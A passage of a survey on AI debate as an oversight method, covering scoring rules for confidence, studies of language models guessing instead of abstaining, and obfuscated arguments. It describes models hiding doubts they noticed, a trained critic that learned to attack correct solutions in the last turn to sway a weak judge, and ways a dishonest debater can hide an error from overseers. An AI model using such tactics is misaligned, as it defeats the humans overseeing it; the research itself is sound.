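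On a yes-or-no question, a debater with no idea can say 50%. If its opponent claims 90% confidence in an answer that has only a 60% chance of being right, the debater gains about 0.29 nats on average. Against an opponent who correctly said 60%, it would lose about 0.02. The admission thus beats serious overconfidence and loses slightly to real knowledge, without any separate reward for ignorance. But 50% is also the right figure for a coin known to be fair, so it doesn't show whether the debater lacks knowledge or there is nothing more to know. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* points out that the classical scoring rules are for forecasters whose beliefs fit a single probability distribution. Under these rules, a debater can't report that it has no probability to offer.

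Competition also removes the incentive that proper scores give a lone adviser to steer the client toward an option whose outcome is easier to predict. In an example that Hudson takes from earlier work, one option has a 50% chance of a good outcome and another has a 25% chance. An adviser with a logarithmic score expects −0.69 if the client takes the better option and −0.56 if the client takes the worse one. The adviser therefore does better to say that the better option has only a 20% chance, so that the client takes the other. If two advisers compete and each one's score is subtracted from the other's, an easier prediction helps both equally and the incentive disappears. Hudson's training experiments in a toy environment agreed with the theory.

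Making honesty the best strategy is harder if the result has to be a win or a loss. The winner of a 2017 basketball forecasting contest said he modelled his rivals' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize. Witkowski and colleagues prove that when forecasters care only about winning, no rule without an element of chance can always make honest forecasts strictly best. They propose a lottery in which, with two forecasters whose scores *R*₁ and *R*₂ lie between 0 and 1, the first wins with probability ½ + ½(*R*₁ − *R*₂). Irving and colleagues similarly suggest that noisy win-or-lose judgments can serve as graded scores.

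With the quadratic score, the debater who said 98% would win this lottery 50.02% of the time against the one who said 99.99%. That is far better than 2%, but distinguishing so small an edge from chance would take millions of debates. The logarithmic score separates the two much more sharply but has no lower limit, so the lottery cannot use it. Witkowski and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, no other honest contest can reliably favour the forecaster with the better logarithmic score.

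### Claims that depend on each other

Separate probabilities for individual claims can misrepresent what a debater knows. Suppose Bob argues that claims A and B are both true and that together they refute Alice's answer. Alice has good reason to think A and B cannot both be true, but she does not know which is false, so she gives each a 50% chance. A judge who treated the claims as independent would multiply these probabilities and give Bob's argument a 25% chance of being right, although Alice is sure it fails.

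The fix is for both debaters to take Bob's claims in order and assume, at each one, that his earlier claims are true. Alice then gives A a 50% chance of being true, and gives B a 0% chance if A is true, so by her estimates Bob's argument has no chance of being right. If A is true, the score for B rewards her for knowing that B would then be false. If A is false, Bob's argument has already failed.

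This lets Alice state her doubt precisely without claiming to know where the error is. But in a longer argument, her figures look odd. Suppose exactly one of ten claims is false and each is equally likely to be the false one. She should give the first a 90% chance, the second 8/9 if the first is true, the third 7/8 if the first two are true, and so on, down to 0% for the last. If the other nine were true, she would have to reject the tenth and persuade the judge that she was right, without having found anything wrong with it.

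### When the judge's belief replaces the truth

All these scores require someone to eventually find out whether a claim is true. Kovařík and Carey model a debate in which nobody does, and the judge's final belief is used in place of the truth. If the debaters answer *a*₁ and *a*₂ and the judge ends with belief *b*, the first debater receives |*b* − *a*₂| − |*b* − *a*₁| and the second receives the negative of that. Each debater scores higher when its own answer is closer to *b* and when its opponent's answer is farther from *b*.

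The judge may end with one belief if the debater arguing for a low figure speaks last, and another if the debater arguing for a high figure does. Kovařík and Carey prove that, if the speaking order is random, the best answers are those between these two beliefs. The payoffs therefore favour the accurate answer only if both beliefs are close to the truth.

When the question is whether an even number of the ten switches are on, these payoffs make 50% the single best answer, even for debaters who know the truth. Answering 50% amounts to admitting that the debate cannot settle the question. But the same payoffs lead debaters to give the false answer "1 in 128" to the other question about the switches, because they reward predicting the judge well. A good prediction resembles an honest admission only when the judge is suitably unsure.

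Payoffs based on distance also rely on debaters being able to predict the judge. Suppose the judge will end up certain, and a debater thinks there is an 80% chance that the verdict will be "yes". If the debater says 80%, its average distance from the judge's belief is 0.32. If it says 100%, the average is 0.2, so it should exaggerate. Squaring the distances removes this incentive, because the average is then 0.16 for saying 80% and 0.2 for saying 100%.

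Kovařík and Carey find better results for two special kinds of question. In one, each fact can matter at most half as much as the one before, and each statement reveals one binary digit of a fact. If the answer can vary by at most 1, the error is no more than 1/8 after each debater has made nine statements, and no more than 1/32 after each has made 25.

The other kind has independent pieces of evidence, which they think is often a reasonable approximation, for example when choosing a car. The judge can then add up the evidence in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance that something is true to the chance that it is false. Both debaters should use their strongest evidence, and there is a single best answer whoever speaks first. Its error in log-odds is the difference between the amounts of evidence the two sides leave unused, so a short debate can be accurate if both leave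 out about the same amount.

Suppose the judge is deciding whether a used car is reliable and starts at 50%, or log-odds of 0. The evidence in favour has strengths of 2, 1 and 0.5, and the evidence against has strengths of 1 and 0.5. All five pieces add up to log-odds of 2, or 88%. After one statement from each side, the judge is at 2 − 1 = 1, or 73%. After two from each side, the judge is at 1.5, or 82%.

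If the debaters present their strongest evidence first and the judge knows that there are only five pieces, the judge can use Kovařík and Carey's bound to calculate how far the remaining evidence could move the answer. After one statement each, three pieces remain, none stronger than 2, so the log-odds could still change by 6 in either direction. The debate could still end with the car judged almost certainly reliable or almost certainly unreliable, so a debater who says that the question is unsettled is right. After two statements each, one piece remains, no stronger than 1. The final probability that the car is reliable must lie between 62% and 92%, so the judge can reject a claim that the debate cannot show whether the car is probably reliable.

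## Whether language models know and say what they do not know

All these scores assume that a debater can tell how likely it is to be right and will learn to say so if that raises its score. Most of the evidence on both points comes from language models answering questions without an opponent.

### Why models learn to guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) argues that models learn to guess because of how they are usually tested. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose two models each know the answers to 60% of a multiple-choice test with four options per question. If one admits ignorance on the rest and the other guesses, the first scores 60% and the second about 70%. Developers who want high scores will favour the model that guesses.

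Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than for a fair answer containing false statements. Language models grade four of the ten, so a wrong answer that sounds right may sometimes get credit.

Some errors begin earlier, when a model first learns by imitating a huge amount of text. Some facts in that text, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage. It could avoid these errors by saying it did not know, but the later tests do not reward that.

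Kalai and colleagues' argument is about incentives, and they did not test it by training models. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for it. The researchers compared versions of one model saved at successive stages of training, and found that the model became worse at abstaining after the last stage, which rewarded only verifiably correct outputs.

### How often models abstain

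Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025 on 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. Some of these rest on a false premise. Others leave out something essential, as when an owner asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without stating the dog's weight. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Training models to reason at length before answering reduced abstention by 24% on average, but made them more accurate on questions that have answers.

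These models often wrote doubts in their reasoning that they left out of their final answers, which suggests that they noticed the problem and did not report it. But one of them had learned to question itself constantly, and when Kirichenko and colleagues counted doubts in the reasoning as abstentions, they also flagged more questions that the models could answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models can internally recognise that a problem is unsolvable but fail to say so.

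Instructions only sometimes make models abstain more. The models in *AbstentionBench* abstained more when a prompt described the situations that call for abstention. But Mohamadi, Wang and Li found in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) that leading models almost never abstained on questions in mathematics, medicine and science, even when the prompt warned of severe penalties for errors.

*AbstentionBench* mostly tests whether a model notices that a question has no definite answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests whether a model recognises gaps in its own knowledge, using factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software engineering. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so abstaining does not lower it. Models are given a prompt, quoted in *Beyond Confidence* (2026), stating that admitting ignorance is better than answering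 wrongly.

The test also reports a "hallucination rate". Of the questions a model did not answer correctly, this is the share on which it gave a wrong answer instead of a partial answer or an admission of ignorance. In late 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. It must therefore have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, out of the 21% it did not get right, which is a hallucination rate of about 57%. The lowest rate was 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon.

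About 87% of the model's full answers were right, so a rate of 57% does not mean that most of its answers were guesses. The rate ignores every question a model gets right, so a model that knows a lot is measured only on the few hard questions that are left. A model that answered every question and got 95% right would have a rate of 100%. A model that got 20% right, got 20% wrong and abstained on the rest would have a rate of only 25%, although it would give four times as many wrong answers as the first.

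Some of the guesses may also be reasonable, because with these scores a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure, and it will sometimes be wrong. A low rate does not require much knowledge. The small model LFM3-1.7B had a rate of 8%, and a model that refused every question would have a rate of zero.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) found that all but three of the models tested were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one, and that general ability did not reliably predict a low hallucination rate. The gap between hallucination rates of 4% and 57% among leading models a year later suggests that ability is still not a reliable predictor, and that how developers train a model matters a great deal.

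### Rewarding abstention in training

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, tested the effect of rewards directly by training two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on factual questions with known answers. A right answer scored 1 and a wrong one −1. Abstaining scored 0 in the main version and higher or lower in others.

The table shows the results for Llama when it could consult retrieved documents. The second column gives the confidence above which an ideal agent would answer, calculated with the threshold formula for single agents.

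| Reward for abstaining | Ideal threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1 (same as an error) | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

When abstaining earned no more than an error, the model almost stopped abstaining, as Kalai and colleagues would predict. Raising the reward for abstaining to 0 halved the errors and lowered the share of right answers by less than four percentage points.

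The table also roughly indicates whether the model knew which answers were doubtful. When the reward rises from 0 to 0.5, an ideal agent gives up the answers it is 50% to 75% sure of. Llama gave up 9.7 percentage points of answers, and 6.1 of those points, or 63%, were right. The step from −0.5 to 0 fits less well, because an ideal agent would give up answers it is 25% to 50% sure of, and only 13% of those Llama gave up were right. These figures are only suggestive because they are net changes between separate training runs.

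Without the documents, Llama's errors on four test sets fell from 53.1% to 20.5% on average, while its right answers fell only from 32.1% to 31.0%. Qwen's errors fell from 61.4% to 12.9%, but its caution also lost it more right answers, which fell from 22.7% to 18.6%.

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusted the reward for abstaining based on the results of the model's several attempts at a question. This beat a fixed reward on 17 of 31 test sets without reducing accuracy.

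A model trained in this way has one fixed level of caution. Kalai and colleagues would prefer the prompt to state how sure the model should be before it answers, along with the matching penalty for errors. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) explains why an earlier attempt to train a model to follow such targets failed. The usual training algorithm samples several responses to a question, subtracts their average reward from each one's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation. If half the responses are abstentions, which earn 0, and half are errors, the adjusted rewards are 1 and −1 whether each error earns −1 or −9, so the heavier penalty has no effect. The size of the penalty has some effect only when a group contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare. Wei and colleagues used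 the same algorithm, which may be one reason their results fit the thresholds only roughly.

He and colleagues removed the division and kept very large penalties from dominating training. When they raised the target accuracy from 10% to 90%, their smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, went from abstaining on about 19% of questions to about 49%. The accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target. On a set of obscure factual questions, even their larger model, with 30 billion parameters, missed its targets by 37 percentage points on average, about the same as a model trained only to be correct. It abstained more often than that model, but its answers were about as unreliable.

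Penalties for errors can also make a model stop answering altogether. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on a mixture of easy and hard questions, chosen so that answering all of them would lose points on average. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering fell from 100% to below 1% on 500 easy questions that were not in the training set. When they forced it to answer these questions, it was still right at least 94% of the time.

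Training on the hard questions had taught the model to answer less often in general. Once it almost never answered, it received almost no rewards or penalties that could teach it to answer again. When Che and colleagues removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones. A model with 7 billion parameters collapsed into abstaining just as quickly and did not recover for about 6,000 steps. The average reward rises during this collapse because abstaining scores better than being wrong, so the training appears to be going well.

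If a debater falsely claims not to know the answers to easy questions, its opponent could stop this by answering them and winning the debate. But if both debaters are copies of the same network, as Irving and colleagues suggest, they might both stop answering at the same time.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Another approach is to have the model always answer and state how confident it is. Whoever uses the answer can then decide how much confidence is enough.

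In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 7B in this way. The model's reward was 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between its stated confidence and that 1 or 0. At 90% confidence, a right answer therefore scored 0.99 and a wrong one scored −0.81. A wrong answer at 10% confidence scored −0.01.

The test questions required combining several passages of text, some of which had been removed. Training for correctness alone gave 63.0% accuracy, with an average gap of 37 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. Adding the confidence term reduced the gap to 3 points and left accuracy nearly unchanged, at 62.1%. The improvement in calibration carried over only partly to six other test sets, where the gap was 21 points with the confidence term, 46 after training for correctness alone, and 40 before either kind of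 training.

The choice of scoring rule matters here because the model chooses its answer as well as its confidence. Damani and colleagues show that a logarithmic score would not work in place of the squared difference. Suppose the model gives its best answer, which has a 50% chance of being right, and states 50% confidence. Its expected reward is 0.5 for correctness minus 0.69 from the logarithmic score, or −0.19. If it instead gives an answer that is certainly wrong and states 0% confidence, it gets 0. With the squared difference, the honest attempt earns 0.25 on average and the deliberate error still earns 0. If developers added a logarithmic score to a reward for being right, debaters who choose their own answers could also earn more by being deliberately wrong.

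Che and colleagues found that a similar reward did not lead the model to stop answering questions, and that accuracy and calibration improved together. But they used a simple classifier to read the model's confidence from its internal state. They did not test whether the model would state the same confidence in words, which a judge who has only the transcript would need.

### Confidence inside debates

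All these experiments relied on an answer key. If a judge's verdict were the reward instead, training could teach a debater to express whatever level of confidence persuades the judge, whether or not it matches how likely the debater is to be right. A debater also has to revise its confidence as the opponent replies.

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, studied this second problem in 60 policy debates among ten models available in early 2025. After each of its three speeches, a debater privately stated its chance of winning. Since one side wins and the other loses, calibrated debaters would average 50%. The models averaged 72.9% after their opening speeches, before they had seen the opponent's case, and 83.3% after their final ones. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides gave themselves at least a 75% chance of winning by the end.

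Debaters' confidence in winning still rose when they faced copies of the same model, from 64.1% to 75.2%, which rules out the explanation that each debater thought it had a weaker opponent. Confidence rose from 50.0% to 57.1% even when Prasad and Nguyen told the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50%. It rose less, from 67.0% to 70.1%, when they asked debaters to consider why the opponent might win.

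These figures measure the models' confidence that they would win, rather than their confidence that their side was right. Prasad and Nguyen assigned the sides, the policy motions had no established correct answers, and nobody had trained the models to bet accurately. The AI juries were also too inconsistent to establish who had won each debate. But confidence in winning matters for admissions of ignorance, because a debater that always expects to win by answering will rarely admit that it does not know.

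Other studies measure models' confidence in answers that are either right or wrong, but mostly in cooperative debates, where models exchange arguments and revise their answers, and no side wins. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), the models' second-round confidence had a correlation of only 0.10 with whether they were right, and 0.69 with their first-round confidence. Answers given with at least 90% confidence were right about 58% of the time, less often than those given with 60% to 70% confidence. Even so, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better in the second round than in the first.

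*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compares debate with letting a model revise its answer alone. On a set of hard questions, a Qwen model was 4.2 percentage points more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones after revising alone, but only 1.4 points after a debate. Depending on the model, 78.5% to 95.6% of all confidence scores were the maximum, 100, so a judge can learn almost nothing from them about whether an answer is right.

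The two models in *CRAwDAD* (2025), which debated questions of cause and effect, never reported confidence below 60%, and their confidence did not fall when they defended an answer against criticism. They were also more likely to give way to an opponent who sounded more confident, which would give a debater a reason to exaggerate. But debate corrected the first speaker in 577 cases where that speaker had been more than 90% confident in a wrong answer. An opponent can therefore expose some misleading answers even when the debater who gave them was confident.

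Training might teach debaters to report their confidence more accurately. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) describes cooperative debates in which models rate their confidence from 0 to 10, and reinforcement learning rewards them for high ratings when they are right and low ratings when they are wrong. That reward, too, depends on knowing which answers are right.

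## Arguments known to be wrong whose error no one can find

Even a well-calibrated debater can be sure that its opponent's argument is wrong without being able to find the error. It can then honestly say only that some step is false, which admits ignorance of where the error is but not of the answer. An argument is obfuscated if both debaters know that it contains an error but neither can feasibly locate it. Buhl and colleagues consider such arguments the main reason a debate might not reach the verdict that a full examination of every claim would reach. Rewarding the honest admission is difficult because a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument.

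### Physics debates between people

The problem arose at OpenAI, where Barnes and colleagues ran debates in late 2019 with people as both debaters and judges. They took puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*. In one, the question is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. Two people who understood the physics debated the answer in front of a judge who did not. One defended the right answer honestly, and the other defended a clearly worse answer by whatever means worked. Barnes and colleagues aimed for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

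In early debates, the debaters exchanged free text, and even smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate were unreliable. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them or steered the discussion away from their weak points. The researchers therefore divided debates into rounds. Each debater supported a position with two to four claims and raised objections to the other's claims, and the next round dealt with a single disputed objection. Whoever won the last round, which was ideally about one very narrow claim, won the whole debate.

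Dishonest debaters then took advantage of ambiguous words. One argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg's displacement increases and the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and the trapped air, and the debater could switch meanings depending on which step the opponent attacked. The researchers' remedy was cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater as it was when it made the statement. The copy does not know which step is now in dispute, so it cannot tailor its answer to that step. Since nobody can copy a person, the researchers proposed questioning a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate.

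Cross-examination can expose a debater who changes its story, but it cannot produce knowledge that neither side has. Barnes found this when she played both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. She was confident that, without friction, the water had to squirt equally far from both, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. For the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle, which says that at a given height, a fluid's pressure is lower where it flows faster. This suggested that the pressure was higher in one pipe and that its water would squirt farther. But Bernoulli's principle also assumes that no energy is lost, so this argument contradicted the one about perpetual motion. Barnes was fairly sure that the Bernoulli argument contained a mistake, but as the honest debater she could not point to it.

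In these debates, an argument that no one refutes counts as correct. This rule is reasonable if capable debaters can find the flaw in any false argument, as they can in the theoretical version, where they have unlimited computing power. If they can't, a debater who says "I know this is wrong, but I don't know where" is treated as having no objection. A debater trained under this rule would do better to attack a random step with false confidence than to admit not knowing where the error is.

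The judge could perhaps have preferred the argument about perpetual motion because it was simpler. Barnes and colleagues did not want to depend on that preference, since the judge would have to weigh two large arguments against each other. They thought settling one very small claim was more likely to work in subjects the judge does not understand.

### A number that nobody can factor

In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048 to illustrate the problem. This 617-digit number is the product of two large primes that nobody has published. Suppose Bob says, correctly, that the number is not prime. He can show this with a test that recognises non-prime numbers without finding their factors. He also proves in two steps that the test is reliable: a lemma is true, and the lemma implies that the test always works.

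Alice says that RSA-2048 is prime. She makes two claims: it has no prime factor below some number *X*, and it has none above *X*. She picks *X* so that each claim seems equally likely to be the false one. The example is cleanest if both claims cover only factors up to the square root of RSA-2048. Exactly one of its two prime factors lies in that range, so exactly one of the claims is false.

Bob knows that one of them is false because his own proof is sound. If he could reliably tell which, he could repeat the process on smaller and smaller ranges until he had factored the number. When the debaters were counting primes, Bob could always identify the false half because he had unlimited computing power. Here he would have to guess right about a thousand times in a row, and one wrong guess would leave him disputing a true claim. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise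 concludes that the opponent of an obfuscated argument can do no better than guess at random, and describes the problem as an active research area.

Alice can also answer Bob in his own words, saying that her argument shows one of the two steps in his proof must be wrong, but that she does not know which. If the debaters keep dividing either argument into smaller claims, they reach a claim that one side calls true and the other calls very probably true. Every claim in Bob's argument would pass a check, as would nearly every claim in Alice's.

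### One false claim among 1,024

Barnes and Christiano also show how to hide an error in an argument about any topic. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim *F*. She picks another claim, *A*, that has a 50% chance of being true as far as either debater can tell. She then says that *A* is true and that *A* implies *F*, which together would prove *F*. The implication is false only if *A* is true and *F* is false. Since *F* is false, Alice's second statement is false if *A* is true, and her first is false if *A* is false.

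She can split each statement again in a similar way. To defend any statement *S*, she picks a new claim *B* with a 50% chance of being true and says that *B* ⇒ *S* and that (*B* ⇒ *S*) ⇒ *S*. If *S* is true, both of these are true. If *S* is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on *B*. Using *B* to defend *A* and another such claim, *C*, to defend *A* ⇒ *F*, she gets four parts:

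| Part of Alice's argument | When it is false | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| *B* ⇒ *A* | *A* is false and *B* is true | 25% |
| (*B* ⇒ *A*) ⇒ *A* | *A* and *B* are both false | 25% |
| *C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*) | *A* and *C* are both true | 25% |
| (*C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*)) ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*) | *A* is true and *C* is false | 25% |

Exactly one part is false, whatever the truth about *A*, *B* and *C*. Each round of splitting doubles the number of parts and still leaves exactly one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 parts, so checking one at random finds the error about once in a thousand tries. Bob's honest estimate for any single part is a 99.9% chance that it is true.

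The judge learns very little by checking only some of the parts. Suppose the judge thinks an argument with 1,024 parts is equally likely to be sound or to contain one error. If the judge checks 100 random parts and all are true, the chance that the argument is sound rises only to about 53%. A computer could check all 1,024 parts if it could settle each one, but fifty rounds of splitting would produce more than 10¹⁵ parts.

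Choosing more cleverly which parts to check would not help much. An argument in which every part must be true is the extreme case of the sensitivity that Li and colleagues describe. By their theorem, a method that relies only on people's verdicts about the 1,024 parts needs more than 800 verdicts to reach the right answer at least 90% of the time, even if an honest Bob helps the judge choose which parts to check.

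Random checks work much better on a more robust argument, such as one that rests on two-thirds of the published papers. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument in a debate only if it is small enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors. They believe many important decisions cannot be justified by either kind of argument.

A counting example from Barnes and colleagues shows that even an argument with several errors can defeat an honest opponent. Suppose the debaters can count exactly over short ranges but can only estimate over long ones. Alice overstates a total by eight and spreads the excess so that neither half of the range looks wrong. Bob, her honest opponent, has to choose a half at random, and it contains only about half of the excess. After three choices the excess is down to about one, and after several more Bob is probably looking at a range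 where Alice's count is correct.

A judge would be suspicious of a debater who spoke in nested implications, but Barnes and Christiano describe how to do the same in ordinary language. Alice picks a subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if her answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support her answer. She argues that it is true and that it implies her answer, then defends both statements in the same way. If her answer is wrong, she soon has many plausible false claims to use.

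Barnes and Christiano could build such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. But Barnes acknowledged that they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors.

### Telling sound arguments from obfuscated ones

If the judge stopped trusting arguments that nobody had refuted, a debater could defeat any long, sound argument by saying that it contained an error she could not find. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out two honest physics arguments, and in each, less than half of the argument took more than 20 steps. In one of them, the largest disagreement about any final step was between roughly 100% and 96% confidence. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a step to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* reverses the old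 rule by requiring the debater who makes the argument to show where the opponent's doubts are mistaken, but this works only for stable arguments.

A reader of *Debate update* suggested a separate debate about whether an argument looks obfuscated. Barnes called this the obvious next step but doubted that experts could defend their suspicions. For example, a physicist may have learned from many problems that a certain approach tends to get messy, but be unable to justify that intuition in steps a layperson can check.

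The more obvious warning signs are no better, because honest arguments can show them too. An obfuscated argument is not Alice's real reason for believing what she says, but an honest debater may also have to replace the reasoning that convinced it with a longer argument that the judge can follow. Like obfuscated arguments, many honest ones are long and depend on every step.

The debaters could also argue about how hard an error would be to find. In the RSA example, Bob can say that an error in his short proof would be easy to spot, so Alice's failure to name one suggests that there is none. He can add that his own failure to say which of her claims is false doesn't suggest that they are all true, because finding the factors of a huge number is very hard. Bob's admission of ignorance would then be justified, since he has explained why he would be ignorant even if he were right. Barnes and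 Christiano think this could work here, and they do not expect the RSA example itself to cause trouble in real debates. But it is often unclear how hard an error would be to find. People have believed some incorrect proofs for years, so failure to find an error is not always good evidence that there is none.

An opponent might measure a question's difficulty by inventing similar questions whose answers it secretly knows. For example, it can multiply two primes and ask the debater to factor the product. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a task where this is impossible. The debater must find an input that, combined with the question, makes a cryptographic hash function produce a particular output. Such functions scramble their input and are infeasible to run backwards, so the opponent cannot create even one solved example to test the debater with.

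In a comment on that post, one of the researchers suggests giving one debater more computing power, then the other, and seeing whether the winning answer changes. This suits tasks where more work gradually leads to better answers, such as finding the best option. It is less useful for factoring, where there is little partial progress before a factor is found.

Another reader proposed that both debaters write out detailed arguments before the debate, in language the judge can understand. Bob could then search Alice's text for a false or unsupported step. Barnes agreed that this would work and said it was close to how she imagined running debates in practice. But the method only works if the argument is short enough to write down. The original hope was that debaters could explore a small part of an argument far too large to write out, and so show that the whole argument was sound.

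### Requiring the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, develop this option into a protocol with proven guarantees. In its simplest form, it has three steps:

1. Alice writes out every step of her reasoning.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step. If it is right, Alice wins, and otherwise Bob wins.

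In the version of debate that *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) analyses, Alice also wins if Bob never stops her to dispute a step. But the rule is fairer here, because the protocol assumes that Bob can read every step and predict what a person would say about it, so he can find any mistake Alice has made. Bob's proof is short enough to write down, but Alice could not use her RSA argument, because writing it out would mean ruling out more than 10³⁰⁰ possible factors one by one.

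The protocol is "doubly efficient" because it saves work for both the debaters and the judge. If solving the problem takes *T* steps, the honest debater needs only on the order of *T* log *T* steps to win, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays the same no matter how large *T* is. For a long legal contract, for example, people would judge only a small, fixed number of sentences in each round of training.

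People do not always agree, so a second version of the protocol uses probabilities. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out a study and says there is a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks a number of people, and Alice wins if the share who find such a flaw is close enough to 75%.

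This version also needs some robustness, because many tiny errors in the probabilities could together change the result. Suppose that changing every probability by at most some small amount changes the chance of a "yes" by at most *K* times that amount. The number of human judgments then grows with *K*². Even with *K* = 1, the published protocol requires millions of judgments of the disputed step, though a practical version could presumably use far fewer.

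The larger problem is the length of the argument. An AI system may reach an answer through shortcuts it learned in training, each of which would take a person many steps to verify. Suppose it uses 10,000 shortcuts and each takes 10,000 steps to justify, so that the full argument has 100 million steps. Having Alice list the shortcuts and justify only the one that Bob disputes would take just 20,000 steps, but she could then list 10,000 results that neither debater can verify, with exactly one of them false, and Bob would again have to guess which one. Li and colleagues point out that writing out every branch of an argument is infeasible in most cases. If each claim rests on 20 subclaims and there are eight levels of subclaims, the lowest level alone has more than 25 billion claims.

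Doubly-efficient debate therefore protects Bob from arguments that are too long to search by excluding all of them, including the sound ones. Barnes and Christiano think this excludes a great deal, because experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they can write, in a reasonable time, an argument that shows a layperson why.

### Indirect evidence from language models

Experiments with language models have so far tested this problem only indirectly. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to debate reading-comprehension questions under the protocol designed to prevent obfuscation. The models did not learn the protocol well, and their subclaims often had little to do with the claims they were meant to support. Guan and Hou did not build a set of arguments with hidden errors or measure obfuscation, and their debates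 were too shallow to allow much of it. They recommend getting the training to work first, then testing on deep arguments with hidden flaws, where some branches are much harder to check than others.

Other recent experiments mostly use problems that a single criticism can settle. *When does debate help a weak judge?* tested debates about code, logic and mathematics and found no benefit from letting the debaters reply to each other after the critic's opening speech. Obfuscation is mainly a danger when debaters have to follow an argument through many levels, so these debates would be unlikely to reveal it. *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* found that extra rounds helped in some settings, where selecting the debaters' most successful responses had begun to exploit the judge's weaknesses. But its tasks included programming and formal proofs, whose answers a computer can check, and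 exploiting a judge is different from hiding an error from the opponent.

Debaters have also learned the opposite trick in training, which is to cast unfounded doubt on a sound argument. *Research update: RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift* (2026) describes debates about competition mathematics between Qwen models with 30 billion parameters, judged by a Llama model with 8 billion. The critic learned to condemn every solution harshly, for example by calling it incomplete or short of a full proof. In longer debates, it first said the solution appeared correct and then attacked it in the final turn, when the other debater could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

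The critic was rewarded only when the judge rejected a solution, whether or not its criticism was honest. The solutions still became more accurate during training, although these results come from a single random seed. If a weak judge will accept forceful language without being shown an error, a critic like this does not even need to claim that the error is hard to find.

Judges can also go wrong because they expect one side to be right. Barnes and colleagues told their judges to assume that at least one debater was completely honest. In experiments that Elasky and Nakasako report, two GPT-5 debaters each proposed a solution to a programming problem. When both solutions were wrong, the judge's verdicts were right 11% of the time after a debate, compared with 62% when the debaters argued for their solutions without answering each other. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that a judge who sees two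 confident debaters answering each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right.

Letting the judge check a few facts may not help either. In *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, a 70-billion-parameter judge sided with the dishonest debater in 1.9% of debates when it could check nothing, 9.4% when it could ask two questions and 5.3% when it could ask five. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, two questions raised the dishonest debater's win rate from 18.6% to 26.1%. The judge may have given too much weight to the few claims it had confirmed. That would be a serious weakness against an argument with one error among 1,024 parts, where almost every check would find no error. With twenty questions, the larger judge made no mistakes in 39 debates, but these debates involved so few facts that twenty questions removed most of the judge's disadvantage.

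## Stating doubt as probabilities: prover-estimator debate

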